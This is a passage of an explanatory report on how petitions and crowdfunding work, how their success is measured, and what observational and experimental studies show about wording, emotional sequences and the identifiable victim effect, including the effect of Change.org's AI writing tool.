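# AI-written appeals in petitions and crowdfunding, and the emotional and persuasive features that predict success

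## How petitions and crowdfunding work, and how an appeal's success is measured

An online petition is a web page that asks someone in power to do something and lets readers sign in support. A crowdfunding campaign is a web page that asks many people for small sums of money. Both depend on an appeal, which in this report means any text or conversation that asks someone to sign, give money or grant a request. People with a cause used to write these appeals themselves, but now they often use a language model (software that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes new text on request). Change.org, the largest online petition service, built a language model into its petition form in 2023.

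Whether this helps anyone is really three questions, and it is easy to run them together:

1. Does the wording of an appeal affect how many people sign or give?
2. Do language models produce wording of the kind that works?
3. When a language model writes the appeal, do more people actually sign or give?

Petitions written with language models could do no better than earlier ones, even if good wording brings in signatures and the models are good at it. Someone who spent two minutes creating a petition may not bother to send it to forty friends.

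### How a petition runs

On Change.org, a person starting a petition writes a headline and a story, names a decision-maker who could grant the request (a mayor, a school board, a company), adds a picture and sets a signature goal. According to the company's guide, *How Change.org Works for Petition Starters and Campaigns* (2026), a petition appears in the site's search at 5 signatures, and at 10 the site notifies the decision-maker. A local petition to an elected official that collects 100 signatures within 30 days triggers a series of emails to that official, which include an AI-generated summary (*Change.org petition guide*). This presumably means some officials read AI summaries of AI-written petitions. Signers can leave a comment, and supporters can pay to promote the petition as an advertisement. The petition ends when the starter closes it or declares victory.

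Most petitions attract little support, and few succeed. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions posted on Change.org from 2022 to 2024. Only 28.17% reached 10 signatures, and 26.65% received a comment. The people who started them declared victory on 1.38%.

Governments also run petition sites, with much higher signature thresholds. The British government promises an official response to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and those with 100,000 qualify for a debate in Parliament. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) tracked all 19,789 petitions on the British site hourly between August 2011 and February 2013. Half ended with one signature, presumably the creator's. Only 0.7% reached 10,000, and 0.1% reached 100,000.

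The hourly counts also show how little time an appeal has. Yasseri and colleagues modelled growth like this:

$$N(t+1) = N(t)\,(1 + \mu\, r(t))$$

Here N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is a growth rate particular to each petition, and r(t) is the reach of the whole site, which is the same for every petition. The authors estimate that r fell to 0.1% within ten hours. If wording helps, it presumably does so by raising μ, and it has only a few hours to do this before r is close to zero. Petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months averaged 3,000 in the first ten hours. About half of the site's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter. The authors argue that plenty of people are willing to sign because it takes so little effort, and that the hard part is reaching them in time.

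Corpus and colleagues suspect that few people browse Change.org looking for something to sign, and that most arrive from social media, news coverage or a friend's message, although the site's own guides emphasize readers who find petitions there. Earlier research on petitions supports this hypothesis, and the site's current rules are consistent with it. According to Chandrasekar's Change.org help page, *Changing petition status (Closing, Declaring Victory, Reopening)*, people can find a petition with fewer than 5 signatures only if someone shares the link. The first few signatures therefore have to come from people the starter can reach.

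Sharing explains only part of a petition's success. *Online Petitioning Through Data Exploration and What We Found There* (2018), an analysis of the campaign site Avaaz, reports a correlation of 0.44 between a petition's signatures and its shares, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It also found 25 petitions with more than 500,000 signatures and fewer than 100 shares. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021), a study of British petitions on Twitter, reports that 38% of successful petitions had no notable burst of common Twitter activity. The typical tweet linked to a petition that had over 104,000 signatures, which suggests that a lot of sharing comes after success.

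### Three kinds of crowdfunding

In reward-based crowdfunding, people pledge money towards a project such as an album or a film and usually get something in return, often a copy. Kickstarter is the best-known site. The creator sets a funding goal and a deadline of 1 to 60 days, and cannot change either after launch. According to Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?*, nobody pays anything if the pledges fall short. About 41% of projects succeed, and backers had funded 292,730 projects by January 2026, according to EBSCO. Projects that fail mostly do so early. In an earlier count of some 625,000 launches on Kickstarter's *Stats* page, 9% of projects never got a pledge, while 79% of those that passed a fifth of their goal reached it.

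Donation-based crowdfunding offers donors nothing in return. GoFundMe, the largest such site, tells organisers to explain their need in one to three paragraphs, send the link to their closest friends and family, and then post it more widely. Organisers keep whatever they raise, even if they miss the goal, but they often raise very little. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,274 GoFundMe campaigns that small businesses started in 2020, over 40% of which had raised nothing. Medical campaigns raise more, but seldom as much as they ask for. *Primary Health Conditions Among Medical Crowdfunding Campaigns in the United States* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 122,682 campaigns, and the median campaign asked for $10,000 and received $2,207. Among campaigns with a stated goal and at least one donation,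 only 9.2% reached the goal within 90 days.

In lending-based crowdfunding, such as on Kiva, people lend $25 or more towards a small loan and the borrower repays them without interest. Kiva first gives borrowers in the United States up to 15 days to find between 5 and 50 lenders among people they know. Strangers can then see the loan for up to 35 days, and if it is not fully funded, the lenders get their money back. In most other countries, a local lending organisation handles the loan and usually pays it out before the appeal goes online.

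Kiva requires borrowers to seek support from people they know, and campaigns on other sites seem to rely on such support too. In an older survey that AARP reported, 46% of people who had given to a crowdfunding campaign had given to a friend, 24% to a relative and 35% to a stranger. AP-NORC's *Crowdfunding contributions tend to be small donations to help others in need* describes a poll in which 58% of donors had given $50 or less the last time. Even with a well-written page, a family that needs $10,000 would have to find 200 people to give $50 each.

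### What counts as success

Signatures and donations are behavioural outcomes, meaning countable actions. They differ from rated persuasiveness, which is how persuasive readers tell researchers a text is, because a reader can find a petition convincing and still not sign it.

Each outcome is an incomplete measure of success. A signature shows that a person acted, but how many signatures a petition needs depends on its cause. Change.org's guide *From dozens to millions* (2023) describes neighbours in Camden, New Jersey, who stopped an illuminated billboard with a little over 50 signatures, and a campaign on Amazon's plastic packaging that gathered 784,000. Differences in raw totals would mostly reflect audience size, so Corpus and colleagues asked only whether a petition reached 10 signatures, a minimum that even a neighbourhood petition needs. This measure treats a petition with 10 signatures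 the same as one with 10,000.

A comment is a stronger sign of support than a signature alone, because only signers can comment and doing so takes some effort. In the Change.org data, comments are dated but signatures are not, so researchers can check whether each petition received a comment within 30 days. This measure misses people who sign without commenting.

Victory is a poor measure of a petition's success because the person who started the petition declares it. Some starters in the 2022–2024 data declared victory on petitions with no signatures, although Chandrasekar's help page now gives 10 as the minimum. Others may have won but never declared it, and a real victory may owe little to the petition.

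Whether a crowdfunding campaign counts as "funded" depends on a goal that the fundraiser chose, so asking for less makes success easier. *Crowdfunding Campaigns for Paediatric Patients*, a study of Polish medical campaigns, linked modest targets with reaching the goal. On Kickstarter, "funded" also doesn't mean that the project was delivered. *9% of Funded Kickstarter Projects End Up Failing* (Luckerson, 2015) reported on projects that took the money and never delivered. Kiva explains that when a local partner has already paid out a loan, the borrower has the money whether or not Kiva's lenders fully fund it.

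Ye and colleagues used a simpler test, whether a campaign raised any money. This test doesn't depend on the campaign's goal, but it counts a single $5 gift as a success. Zhang, Lyu and Luo (2020), in *What Contributes to a Crowdfunding Campaign's Success?*, divided the money raised by the goal. Their measure distinguishes $5 from $5,000, but it again depends on the goal the campaign chose. Yu and colleagues reasonably warn against treating a missed goal as a failure, since a patient who asks for $20,000 and raises $6,000 has still received $6,000.

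### Turning text into numbers

To compare thousands of appeals, researchers reduce each one to text features: measurable properties such as length, reading grade, variety of vocabulary or the share of emotion words. A very short appeal is enough to show how this works:

> We are sad and we are afraid for the children.

A word-category count compares each word in a text with lists that people have drawn up in advance. If two words in a ten-word sentence, such as "sad" and "afraid", are on the emotion list, the sentence scores 20%. The most common program in this research is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Zhang and colleagues computed 92 LIWC features for each campaign, including "social" and "affect" words. Because the count ignores negation, "sad" still counts as an emotion word in "We are not sad." Such counts are therefore a rough guide to emotional appeals, meaning wording meant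 to make readers feel something as a reason to act.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence has 12 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59, or about 2.5. "Implement comprehensive protections for local children" is four words shorter, but its 15 syllables raise the grade to about 16, beyond the end of high school, even though nobody needs a university degree to understand it. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so one official-sounding verb can change the grade a lot.

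The measure of vocabulary variety starts with the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "We" and "are" each occur twice, so the example has 8 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so Corpus and colleagues used a moving average. They took the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averaged the results. A higher score means more varied wording, not necessarily better wording.

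These counts cannot show whether a text explains why the money is urgent. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge 11 features of this kind, such as urgency and a plan for spending the money, and added them to 105 features drawn from word lists.

### Why a predictor may not be a cause

A study that compares the features of existing appeals with their outcomes is observational, because the researcher does not decide which wording each appeal uses. A link between a feature and success in such a study is therefore not enough reason to advise everyone to use that feature.

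Suppose Maria and Tom each start a petition for a new bus stop. Maria writes well and has 600 friends online, while Tom writes clumsily and has 30. If one friend in twenty signs regardless of what the petition says, Maria gets 30 signatures and Tom gets one or two. A researcher comparing the two pages would see that the well-written petition got about twenty times as many signatures, even though Tom would still have got only one or two with Maria's text.

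Something like this probably happens in the real data. Ye and colleagues found that campaigns from cities with more graduates and higher incomes were more likely to raise money. Educated people may write better appeals, but they also tend to have richer friends. A researcher can compare campaigns from similar cities to adjust for this, but can only adjust for what the data contain, and a petition page does not show how many friends its author has.

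Success can also lead to more success, or change the text of an appeal. GoFundMe's search results favour campaigns that are already doing well, according to *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns*, so a small early lead can grow for reasons unrelated to the writing. And someone whose petition has just passed 5,000 signatures may add a paragraph thanking everyone, in which case gratitude would predict success only because it was added afterwards.

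### Experiments and difference-in-differences

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of an appeal's wording is a randomised experiment, in which something like a coin toss decides which version each reader sees. The two groups are then alike on average in their friends, income and mood, so a difference in what they do comes from the wording or from luck.

Luck affects the results more than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of a petition, and 10% sign version A while 12% sign version B, a difference of 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so version B might be slightly worse. With 10,000 readers for each version and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.9 points.

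Often nobody ran an experiment, but a company launched a tool in some countries before others. Researchers usually analyse this kind of natural experiment with difference-in-differences. They take the change in the group that got the tool and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that did not. The invented example below uses the share of petitions that reach 10 signatures.

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
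|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (gets the tool) | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Southland (does not) | 26% | 21% | −5 points |

Northland fell by 2 points with the tool, while Southland fell by 5 points without it, perhaps because of the season. The estimated effect is −2 − (−5) = +3 points, so the tool helped, although Northland's figures alone would suggest harm. The estimate doesn't depend on Northland's higher starting point, but it does assume that Northland would also have fallen by 5 points without the tool. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can't observe it directly, but they can check whether the two countries moved together before the launch. Even if they did, an election in Northland in the month of the launch would distort the estimate, because the election's effect would be counted as the tool's.

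With many weeks and several countries, the same subtraction becomes a regression:

$$Y_{c,t} = \alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta \cdot \text{Treated}_{c,t} + \epsilon_{c,t}$$

Y is the outcome in country c in week t. The term α accounts for lasting differences between countries, λ accounts for anything that affected all countries that week, and ε is noise. "Treated" is 1 when the country has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect, the +3 in the example. Corpus and colleagues used this design on Change.org, whose AI writing tool reached the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before Australia, and found that the tool changed the text of petitions without improving their outcomes.

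The β in such a study is an access effect, meaning the average effect of being offered the tool across those who used it and those who did not. If 60% of Northland's petition writers used the tool and it made no difference to the rest, the gain among users was 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points. This calculation fails if the tool also affects non-users' petitions, for instance because readers who have seen too many machine-written petitions grow wary of all petitions.

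## Kickstarter, GoFundMe and Reddit requests: the wording that goes with funding

Most studies of wording in crowdfunding appeals are observational. Researchers look for words that funded campaigns share and failed ones lack. People wrote most of these appeals before language models could write well, so the studies can help answer whether wording matters at all, leaving aside who or what wrote the appeal.

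### Winning and losing phrases on Kickstarter

Mitra and Gilbert (2014), in *The Language that Gets People to Give*, analysed 45,810 Kickstarter projects from a list of everything launched on the site up to June 2012. Just over half had reached their goal. They split the text of each page, including the list of rewards, into single words, word pairs and three-word sequences, which produced about 9 million different phrases. They kept only phrases that occurred at least 50 times and in all 13 of Kickstarter's categories. The category rule excluded phrases like "our menu", which might have predicted success or failure only because they mark a food project. This left 20,391. They added 59 controls, such as the goal, the length of the campaign, the category, whether the page had a video, and the number of updates and comments.

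With 20,000 predictors, an ordinary regression would find thousands of patterns that are pure chance. Mitra and Gilbert used a penalised regression, which chooses the weights β to minimise

$$-\ell(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here ℓ(β) measures how well the weights fit the outcomes, and the second term is a penalty for every nonzero weight. A phrase keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. About 5,400 predictors kept nonzero weights.

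Guessing "funded" for every project would be wrong 48.5% of the time. The model with only the controls was wrong 17.0% of the time, and adding the phrases cut that to 2.4%. The paper also attributes 58.56% of "the variance around successful funding" to language, a figure that later papers repeat. It is actually a fall in deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. Deviance was 63,463 with no predictors, 37,526 with the controls and 363 with the phrases as well, and the last drop is 58.56% of the original total. The error rate is the better guide because it was calculated on projects not used to fit the model.

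Even so, an error of 2.4% is hard to believe as a forecast. It means an accuracy of 97.6%, while other attempts to predict crowdfunding success listed by Zhang and colleagues reached 68% and 76%. The most likely explanation is that Mitra and Gilbert downloaded the pages in August 2012, after the campaigns had ended, and creators can edit their pages while a campaign runs. On one page they quote, the creator announces that the project has hit the 50% mark and thanks everyone who has pledged, which a creator with no backers couldn't write. Mitra and Gilbert acknowledge the problem and left out the separate updates page to reduce it, but the main page can change too. Two of their controls, the numbers of updates and comments, also grow during a campaign, so even the 17% figure is not a forecast from launch day.

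The phrases themselves are more interesting than the error rate. Mitra and Gilbert sorted many of the winning ones under well-known principles of persuasion:

| Principle | The idea | A phrase that went with funding |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People return favours | "also receive two", as in two tickets to the premiere |
| Scarcity | People value what is rare or about to run out | "given the chance", as in the chance to buy before the public |
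| Social proof | People do what others are doing | "has pledged" |
| Social identity | People side with their own group | "to build this", about a community that came together |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like | "and encouragement", as in thanks for your support |
| Authority | People defer to experts | "we can afford", about hiring professionals |

Phrases associated with failure include "not been able", "hope to get", "need one" and "even a dollar". The authors think some sound unsure and others sound like grovelling.

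This reading is reasonable, but the data would allow others. The paper uses the phrase with the largest positive weight, "project will be", as an example of both liking ("this project will be a success") and authority (the project will meet union standards). "Cats" is also among the top 100 winning phrases, and the authors' only explanation is that cats are popular on the internet. The weights are also hard to interpret individually. "Pledged" has the most negative weight in the list, −7.12, while "has pledged" has 5.42. Any page with "has pledged" also contains "pledged", so if both weights apply to plain counts, they add up to −1.7. A creator who copied "has pledged" from the list of winning phrases might therefore lower the predicted chance of success.

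*Speaking the same language* applied the same method to over 21,000 Kickstarter film projects and also reports a large fall in the error rate. This result would settle the timing problem only if the study used text saved on launch day.

### "We", "will" and hype

Carradini and Nystrom (2023), in *Elements of an Emergent Style Guide for Kickstarter*, collected the text of 312,529 campaigns in the summer of 2018. They compared how often verbs and the words around them appeared in successful and failed campaigns. "We" was associated with success more often than "I", contractions more often than full forms, and "will" more often than "would". "We're" did especially well. Carradini and Nystrom think these choices build trust, which matters because backers are paying for something that does not exist yet.

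In *Asking is Hard*, a second study of the same campaigns, Carradini and Nystrom (2025) looked at how creators ask for money, using the verbs "need", "raise", "please", "make" and "hope". Indirect requests tended to do better. Successful campaigns more often asked readers to "pledge" or "support" than to give money, and they often presented a contribution as a way to help make the project.

However, "we" may reflect the number of people running a campaign as much as its writing style. A band of five can truthfully write "we", and it also has five sets of friends and relatives to ask for money. Comparing 312,529 campaigns doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of team size any better than comparing 300 would.

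Advice that holds for Kickstarter as a whole may also be wrong for a particular project. In *Framing novelty in crowdfunding*, Kwapisz (2026) studied promotional language, or "hype", in 635 American Kickstarter campaigns from 2010 to 2024. She found no uniform link between total hype and success, but the results differed by type of hype and project category. Words about capability and rigour, such as "tested" and "scientific", were linked to success in technology. Words of attitude and feeling, such as "incredible" and "epic", were linked to success in entertainment. Claims of excellence and status, such as "premier" and "renowned", were linked to failure in design. The link between capability words and success was also more positive when the funding goal was higher, perhaps because people asked to fund something expensive want to know that it will work.

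Kwapisz's sample is small for this many comparisons. Three kinds of hype in five sectors make 15 pairs, with an average of about 127 campaigns per sector. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce roughly one significant result among the 15. The link with the size of the goal is the clearest pattern across sectors. The Montana Standard quotes Kwapisz warning people who write with AI that its hype may be wrong for their industry.

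In *The Persuasive Impact of Text and Audio Features on Technology Crowdfunding Campaigns*, Dousios, Korfiatis and Spanaki (2025) found that short, readable texts and the sentiment of the wording were associated with success in 3,589 Kickstarter technology campaigns. The sound of the pitch video, such as its tone and frequency, also predicted success, and the link was stronger when text and sound were considered together. A study of the text alone would miss this and might attribute some of a good video's effect to the text.

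### Asking strangers for a pizza

On Kickstarter, a well-written pitch may get funded because its product is better. *How to Ask for a Favor* (Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2014) avoids this problem by studying Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza. Everyone asks for the same thing, one person can grant the request, and the giver gets nothing back. The study covers 5,728 requests from people who had asked only once, and 24.6% of those requests succeeded.

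The authors measured need with word lists for five kinds of story: money, job, family, student and craving. The job list includes "unemployment" and "fired", and the craving list includes "birthday", "party" and "beer". They measured generalised reciprocity, which here means a promise to help someone else later, by searching for phrases such as "pay it forward". They measured status by karma, the points that Reddit users collect when others vote for their posts. They then put all the features into one regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held fixed.

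The table converts their estimates into odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A request with the average 24.6% chance of success has odds of 0.33. A picture multiplies those odds by 2.25, to 0.73, or a chance of about 42%.

| Feature of the request | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Asker has posted in the forum before | 3.8 |
| Includes a picture | 2.25 |
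| Promises to pay it forward | 1.4 |
| Each extra 100 words | 1.35 |
| Expresses gratitude | 1.3 |
| Job story | 1.3 |
| Family story | 1.25 |
| Money story | 1.2 |
| Student story | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Craving story | 0.7 |
| Strongly positive sentiment | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Strongly negative sentiment | 0.93 (not significant) |

Need, gratitude, reciprocity and status all mattered. Moving from the bottom tenth of karma to the top tenth multiplied the odds of success by about 3.2, more than any feature of the text. Emotional tone had no clear link with success after controlling for the other features. Of 19 politeness markers tested, including greetings, apologies and indirect phrasing, only gratitude made a difference. The researchers suggest that courtesies add little in a forum meant for pizza requests.

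Althoff and colleagues use the model to show how much a writer could gain. It predicts a 9.8% chance of success for a 50-word request about a craving, and 19.4% for one of the same length about money and job trouble. For a 150-word request with a picture, thanks and a promise to pay it forward, it predicts 56.8%. But these predictions are about different people, and nobody tested rewritten versions of the same request. In a sample of 84 pictures, 86% showed some kind of evidence, such as an empty fridge or a letter ending someone's job. Someone who only wants a pizza would not have a letter like that. Givers may be responding to real hardship. If so, better wording would mainly help people in need who have not said so clearly.

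Promises to pay it forward were also a weak predictor of later giving. Among people who got a pizza, 9.9% of those who had made the promise later gave one, compared with 5.9% of all recipients.

The researchers then tested their model on the 30% of requests they had set aside. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen successful request above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing would get 50%. Using only who was asking and when, the model scored 63.8%. Adding the short list of text features raised this to 66.9%, a far smaller gain than on Kickstarter. The pizza model used only information available when the person posted the request, so its estimate of what text adds is probably nearer the truth, at least for short appeals to strangers. Counting every individual word as well raised the score only to 67.2%, so the short list already captured nearly everything a simple word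 count could find.

### "Need" on GoFundMe, "want" on Kickstarter

Reddit requests that told stories of need were more likely to succeed, while Kickstarter projects that used pleading phrases were more likely to fail. Su, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *"Want" versus "Need"*, argue that "I need your help" makes a fundraiser seem dependent, while "I want your help" makes the same person seem more capable. The results may differ between the platforms because dependence is a reason to help a sick neighbour but a concern in someone who has promised to design, manufacture and deliver a product.

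Researchers compared more than 200,000 campaigns and found, as they expected, that "need" was associated with more money on GoFundMe, where donors get nothing back, and "want" with more money on Kickstarter. In four follow-up experiments, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, students read appeals for projects such as a documentary series about nature in Antarctica and said what they were willing to contribute. The appeals used either "want" or "need", with or without the offer of a reward. Again, "want" worked better with a reward and "need" worked better without one.

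This is stronger evidence than a correlation from either site alone, because it is hard to think of a confounder that would favour "need" on one site and "want" on the other, and also produce the same pattern in a randomised experiment. But the experiments measured how much students were willing to give to appeals invented by the researchers, so the size of the effect on real campaigns is uncertain.

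An apparent effect of wording can come from the topic of the appeal. Among the GoFundMe campaigns that Zhang and colleagues studied, appeals for sports teams did better when they contained more words about health and the body. The researchers suspect that someone in those appeals needed medical treatment. If so, the finding would not help a team raising money for new shirts.

### Sadness first, then caring

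Most studies of emotion count emotional words over a whole text, which treats an appeal that starts sad and ends warm the same as one that does the reverse. Knight, Liu and Kornish (2025), in *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences*, looked at the order. They collected 14,114 medical appeals from GoFundMe, each between 100 and 250 words long, and split each one into a first and a second half by counting sentences. A language model trained on Reddit posts that people had labelled for emotion then marked each half for sadness, fear, caring or a neutral tone. Consider this invented appeal:

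> In March the doctors told Dana that the cancer was back, and she cried the whole way home. Her neighbours have looked after the children every night since, and we all want her to know how loved she is.

The model would probably mark the first sentence as sad and the second as caring. Four possible labels for each half give 16 sequences, and the authors estimated a separate weight for each one:

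$$\log\frac{\text{raised}}{\text{goal}} = \sum_{a,b} \beta_{ab}\,F_a S_b + \text{controls} + \epsilon$$

F is 1 if the first half of the text shows emotion a, S is 1 if the second half shows emotion b, and β is the weight for that pair. The controls are the campaign's goal and age, the text's length, and how positive each half is overall.

Over the whole text, caring went with more money, fear with less, and sadness made no difference. Caring mattered mostly in the second half of the text. Among the sequences of emotions, sadness followed by caring had the clearest link with success. Its weight of 0.208 means that appeals with this sequence raised about 23% more of their goal than similar appeals without it, or roughly $2,460 instead of $2,000. Appeals that stayed neutral throughout raised about 18% less.

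The sequences add very little to the prediction. The model with whole-text emotions explained 13.2% of the variation in money raised, compared with 13.4% for the model that scored each half separately and 13.3% for the model with sequences. The simpler advice to end on a caring note therefore fits the data about as well as the advice to move from sadness to caring.

Knight and colleagues knew that their correlations might not show cause and effect. Someone with a supportive family, for example, can write a warm ending and also get donations from relatives. So they had online participants rewrite 40 randomly chosen appeals to follow a particular sequence without changing the facts. The participants worked from drafts by ChatGPT, because people rewriting without help tended to make the appeals worse. Other participants then rated the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10.

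Rewrites that shifted from sadness to caring scored 0.70 points higher on how moved readers felt and 0.50 points higher on how likely they were to donate. Rewrites made the same way but without any instruction about emotion scored no better than the originals, so general polishing by ChatGPT can't explain the gain.

For other sequences, the two tests gave conflicting results. Appeals that went from sadness to a neutral tone had raised more money on GoFundMe, but rewriting appeals this way did not help. Appeals that went from a neutral tone to fear had raised much less, yet the rewrites made readers say they were more likely to donate. The paper suggests that people who have good reason to expect failure write fearful endings. The GoFundMe result for fear was also fragile, since only about 30 of the 14,114 appeals (0.2%) ended in fear.

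These outcomes are still ratings rather than donations. To check whether such ratings relate to money raised, the researchers had asked 100 people to rate 50 other appeals. Appeals that moved readers more, or that they said they would donate to, had raised more money, but ratings of writing quality and authenticity were not clearly related to the amount raised. Another weakness is that participants ranked the different versions by emotion just before rating them, which may have drawn their attention to what differed between the versions.

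The researchers propose that the sequence works because readers come to identify with the person in the story. In University of Colorado Boulder's *The science behind successful holiday fundraising stories* (2025), Liu says that sadness signals the problem, and caring shows the gratitude and humanity of the person asking. In a follow-up with 396 participants, higher identification with that person accounted for 0.54 points of a 0.85-point gain in stated willingness to donate, while being absorbed in the story accounted for almost none. Participants rated identification and willingness to donate in the same survey, so the link may partly reflect people giving high ratings to whatever they liked.

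Research on redemption stories suggests something similar. UBC Magazine's *When charities use redemption stories, they get more donations* describes a review of more than 500 GoFundMe stories. The researchers looked at people who start badly, perhaps through their own fault, and then turn their lives around. These stories also move from bad to better, but they concern a person's conduct more than the tone of the writing.

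### Why studies of emotional tone disagree

The results on emotion do not fit together well:

- Sentiment went with success in Kickstarter technology campaigns, but Mitra and Gilbert found no significant difference in sentiment between funded and unfunded projects across the whole site.
- Caring words went with money on GoFundMe, while positive and negative tone made no clear difference to pizza requests, although both are appeals for help with no reward.
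- Fear went with less money on GoFundMe. *The Impact of Social Threat Framing on Crowdfunding Performance* covers 217 American firms that sold shares to the public online, and it reports that firms which presented a social problem as a threat raised more.
- SeeChange Magazine describes research in which positive emotional language had no significant link with the money a campaign raised per day.

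Platform type explains some of this. Su and colleagues make a good case that signs of dependence help when people give out of kindness and hurt when they expect something back. *Does Sadness Sell?* similarly reports that responses to sad appeals depend on whether a company or a charity is asking. But platform type cannot explain why tone mattered on GoFundMe but not on Reddit, or why Kwapisz found that emotional hype was associated with success in one part of Kickstarter but not generally.

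Much of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Sentiment scores usually measure how positive or negative the words are, so they group fear with sadness, even though Knight and colleagues found that the two had different links with funding. Scores based only on text also miss any emotion in the photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Analysis of Emotional Appeals in Charity Crowdfunding*, studied both the descriptions and the faces in campaign photographs. Emotions in the text predicted the money raised better than emotions on faces did, but appeals with sad faces raised more, and appeals whose text expressed anticipation raised less.

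There is also a case for using less emotion. George Mason University's *"Keep it simple stupid"?* (2023) sums up research by Hong and Hoban on requests for unpaid help as advice to aim for the head, not the heart. Knight and colleagues describe the same research as a model that scores each sentence of an appeal, with specific and concrete sentences scoring higher. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of sad openings, since a sentence like "She cried the whole way home" is both sad and concrete. It is hard to tell from an observational study which of the two qualities brought in the money. Separating them requires an experiment with real donors that varies one and holds the other fixed, as charities have done with mailed letters.

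## Charity letters: randomised tests of emotional appeals

A charity can run a randomised experiment by post. It sends one version of a letter to half of its mailing list and another version to the rest, then counts the donations from each group. Researchers have used experiments like this to test whether emotional wording makes people give.

### One girl or three million children

The best-known idea in this research is the identifiable victim effect, the claim that people help more when an appeal presents a particular victim, with a name, photo or story, than when it presents only numbers. If the effect is real and large, almost every appeal should open by describing one person.

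The classic demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). An experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each one five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person also got an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the $5 to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and a few sentences about her poverty, the threat of hunger and how a gift would change her life. The other gave statistics, such as that three million children in Malawi were short of food. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

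| Average gift out of $5 | Statistics letter | Rokia letter |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

Without the lesson, Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the statistics letter. The lesson closed the gap only by making people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, adding statistics to Rokia's letter also reduced donations. Her letter alone brought in $2.38 on average, the statistics alone $1.14, and both together $1.43. Small and colleagues think that a single child arouses sympathy automatically and that calculation dampens it. In support of this, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had written down how words like "baby" made them feel.

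The direct evidence for sympathy is weaker. In the first experiment, participants also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the letters. The letters also differed in much more than emotion, since only Rokia's had a photo and a promise about what the gift would do.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested the effect of identifying a recipient without giving any details about them. They asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family, and said either that the charity had already selected the family or that it would do so later. People gave more when the family had already been selected. This is good evidence that identification alone increases giving, but it doesn't support emotional wording, because the requests contained none.

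Later research found a much smaller average effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. That is equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between people who saw an identified victim and people who didn't. In the student centre, where gifts had a standard deviation of about $2, the difference would be about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found.

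Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high. Small experiments are easier to publish if they find a big effect than if they find nothing, so an average of published results tends to overstate the effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same studies, correcting for this bias, and found a correlation of 0.002. The largest of the studies, with 12,802 participants, had found 0.004.

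Lee and Feeley suggested that the effect is reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal asks for money or shows a photo of a poor child who bears little blame for the need. The appeal for Rokia closely fits these conditions. But when Maier and colleagues ran their own version of Small and colleagues' experiment, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving (the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original.

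Other results are mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. It suggests that a single victim may move less analytical people, while statistics may move those who want to do the most good. This is possible, but one can explain almost any failed replication by proposing that the effect occurs only in other people. However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, finds that people help less as the number of victims grows. This related effect concerns how many victims there are, not whether readers know who they are.

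The identifiable victim effect is probably close to zero in general, although it may be real in some settings. Even a real effect would not help most people on GoFundMe much, because a medical appeal nearly always has a name and a photo already. Petition starters have more choice, since they can open a petition for a safer crossing with either one injured child or the accident figures.

### A heart or a map of Alaska

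Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth ($1,884 in 2014). People who apply online can donate some of it to Alaskan charities through a programme called Pick.Click.Give. In *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money*, List, Murphy and colleagues (2019) used the programme to test two slogans statewide.

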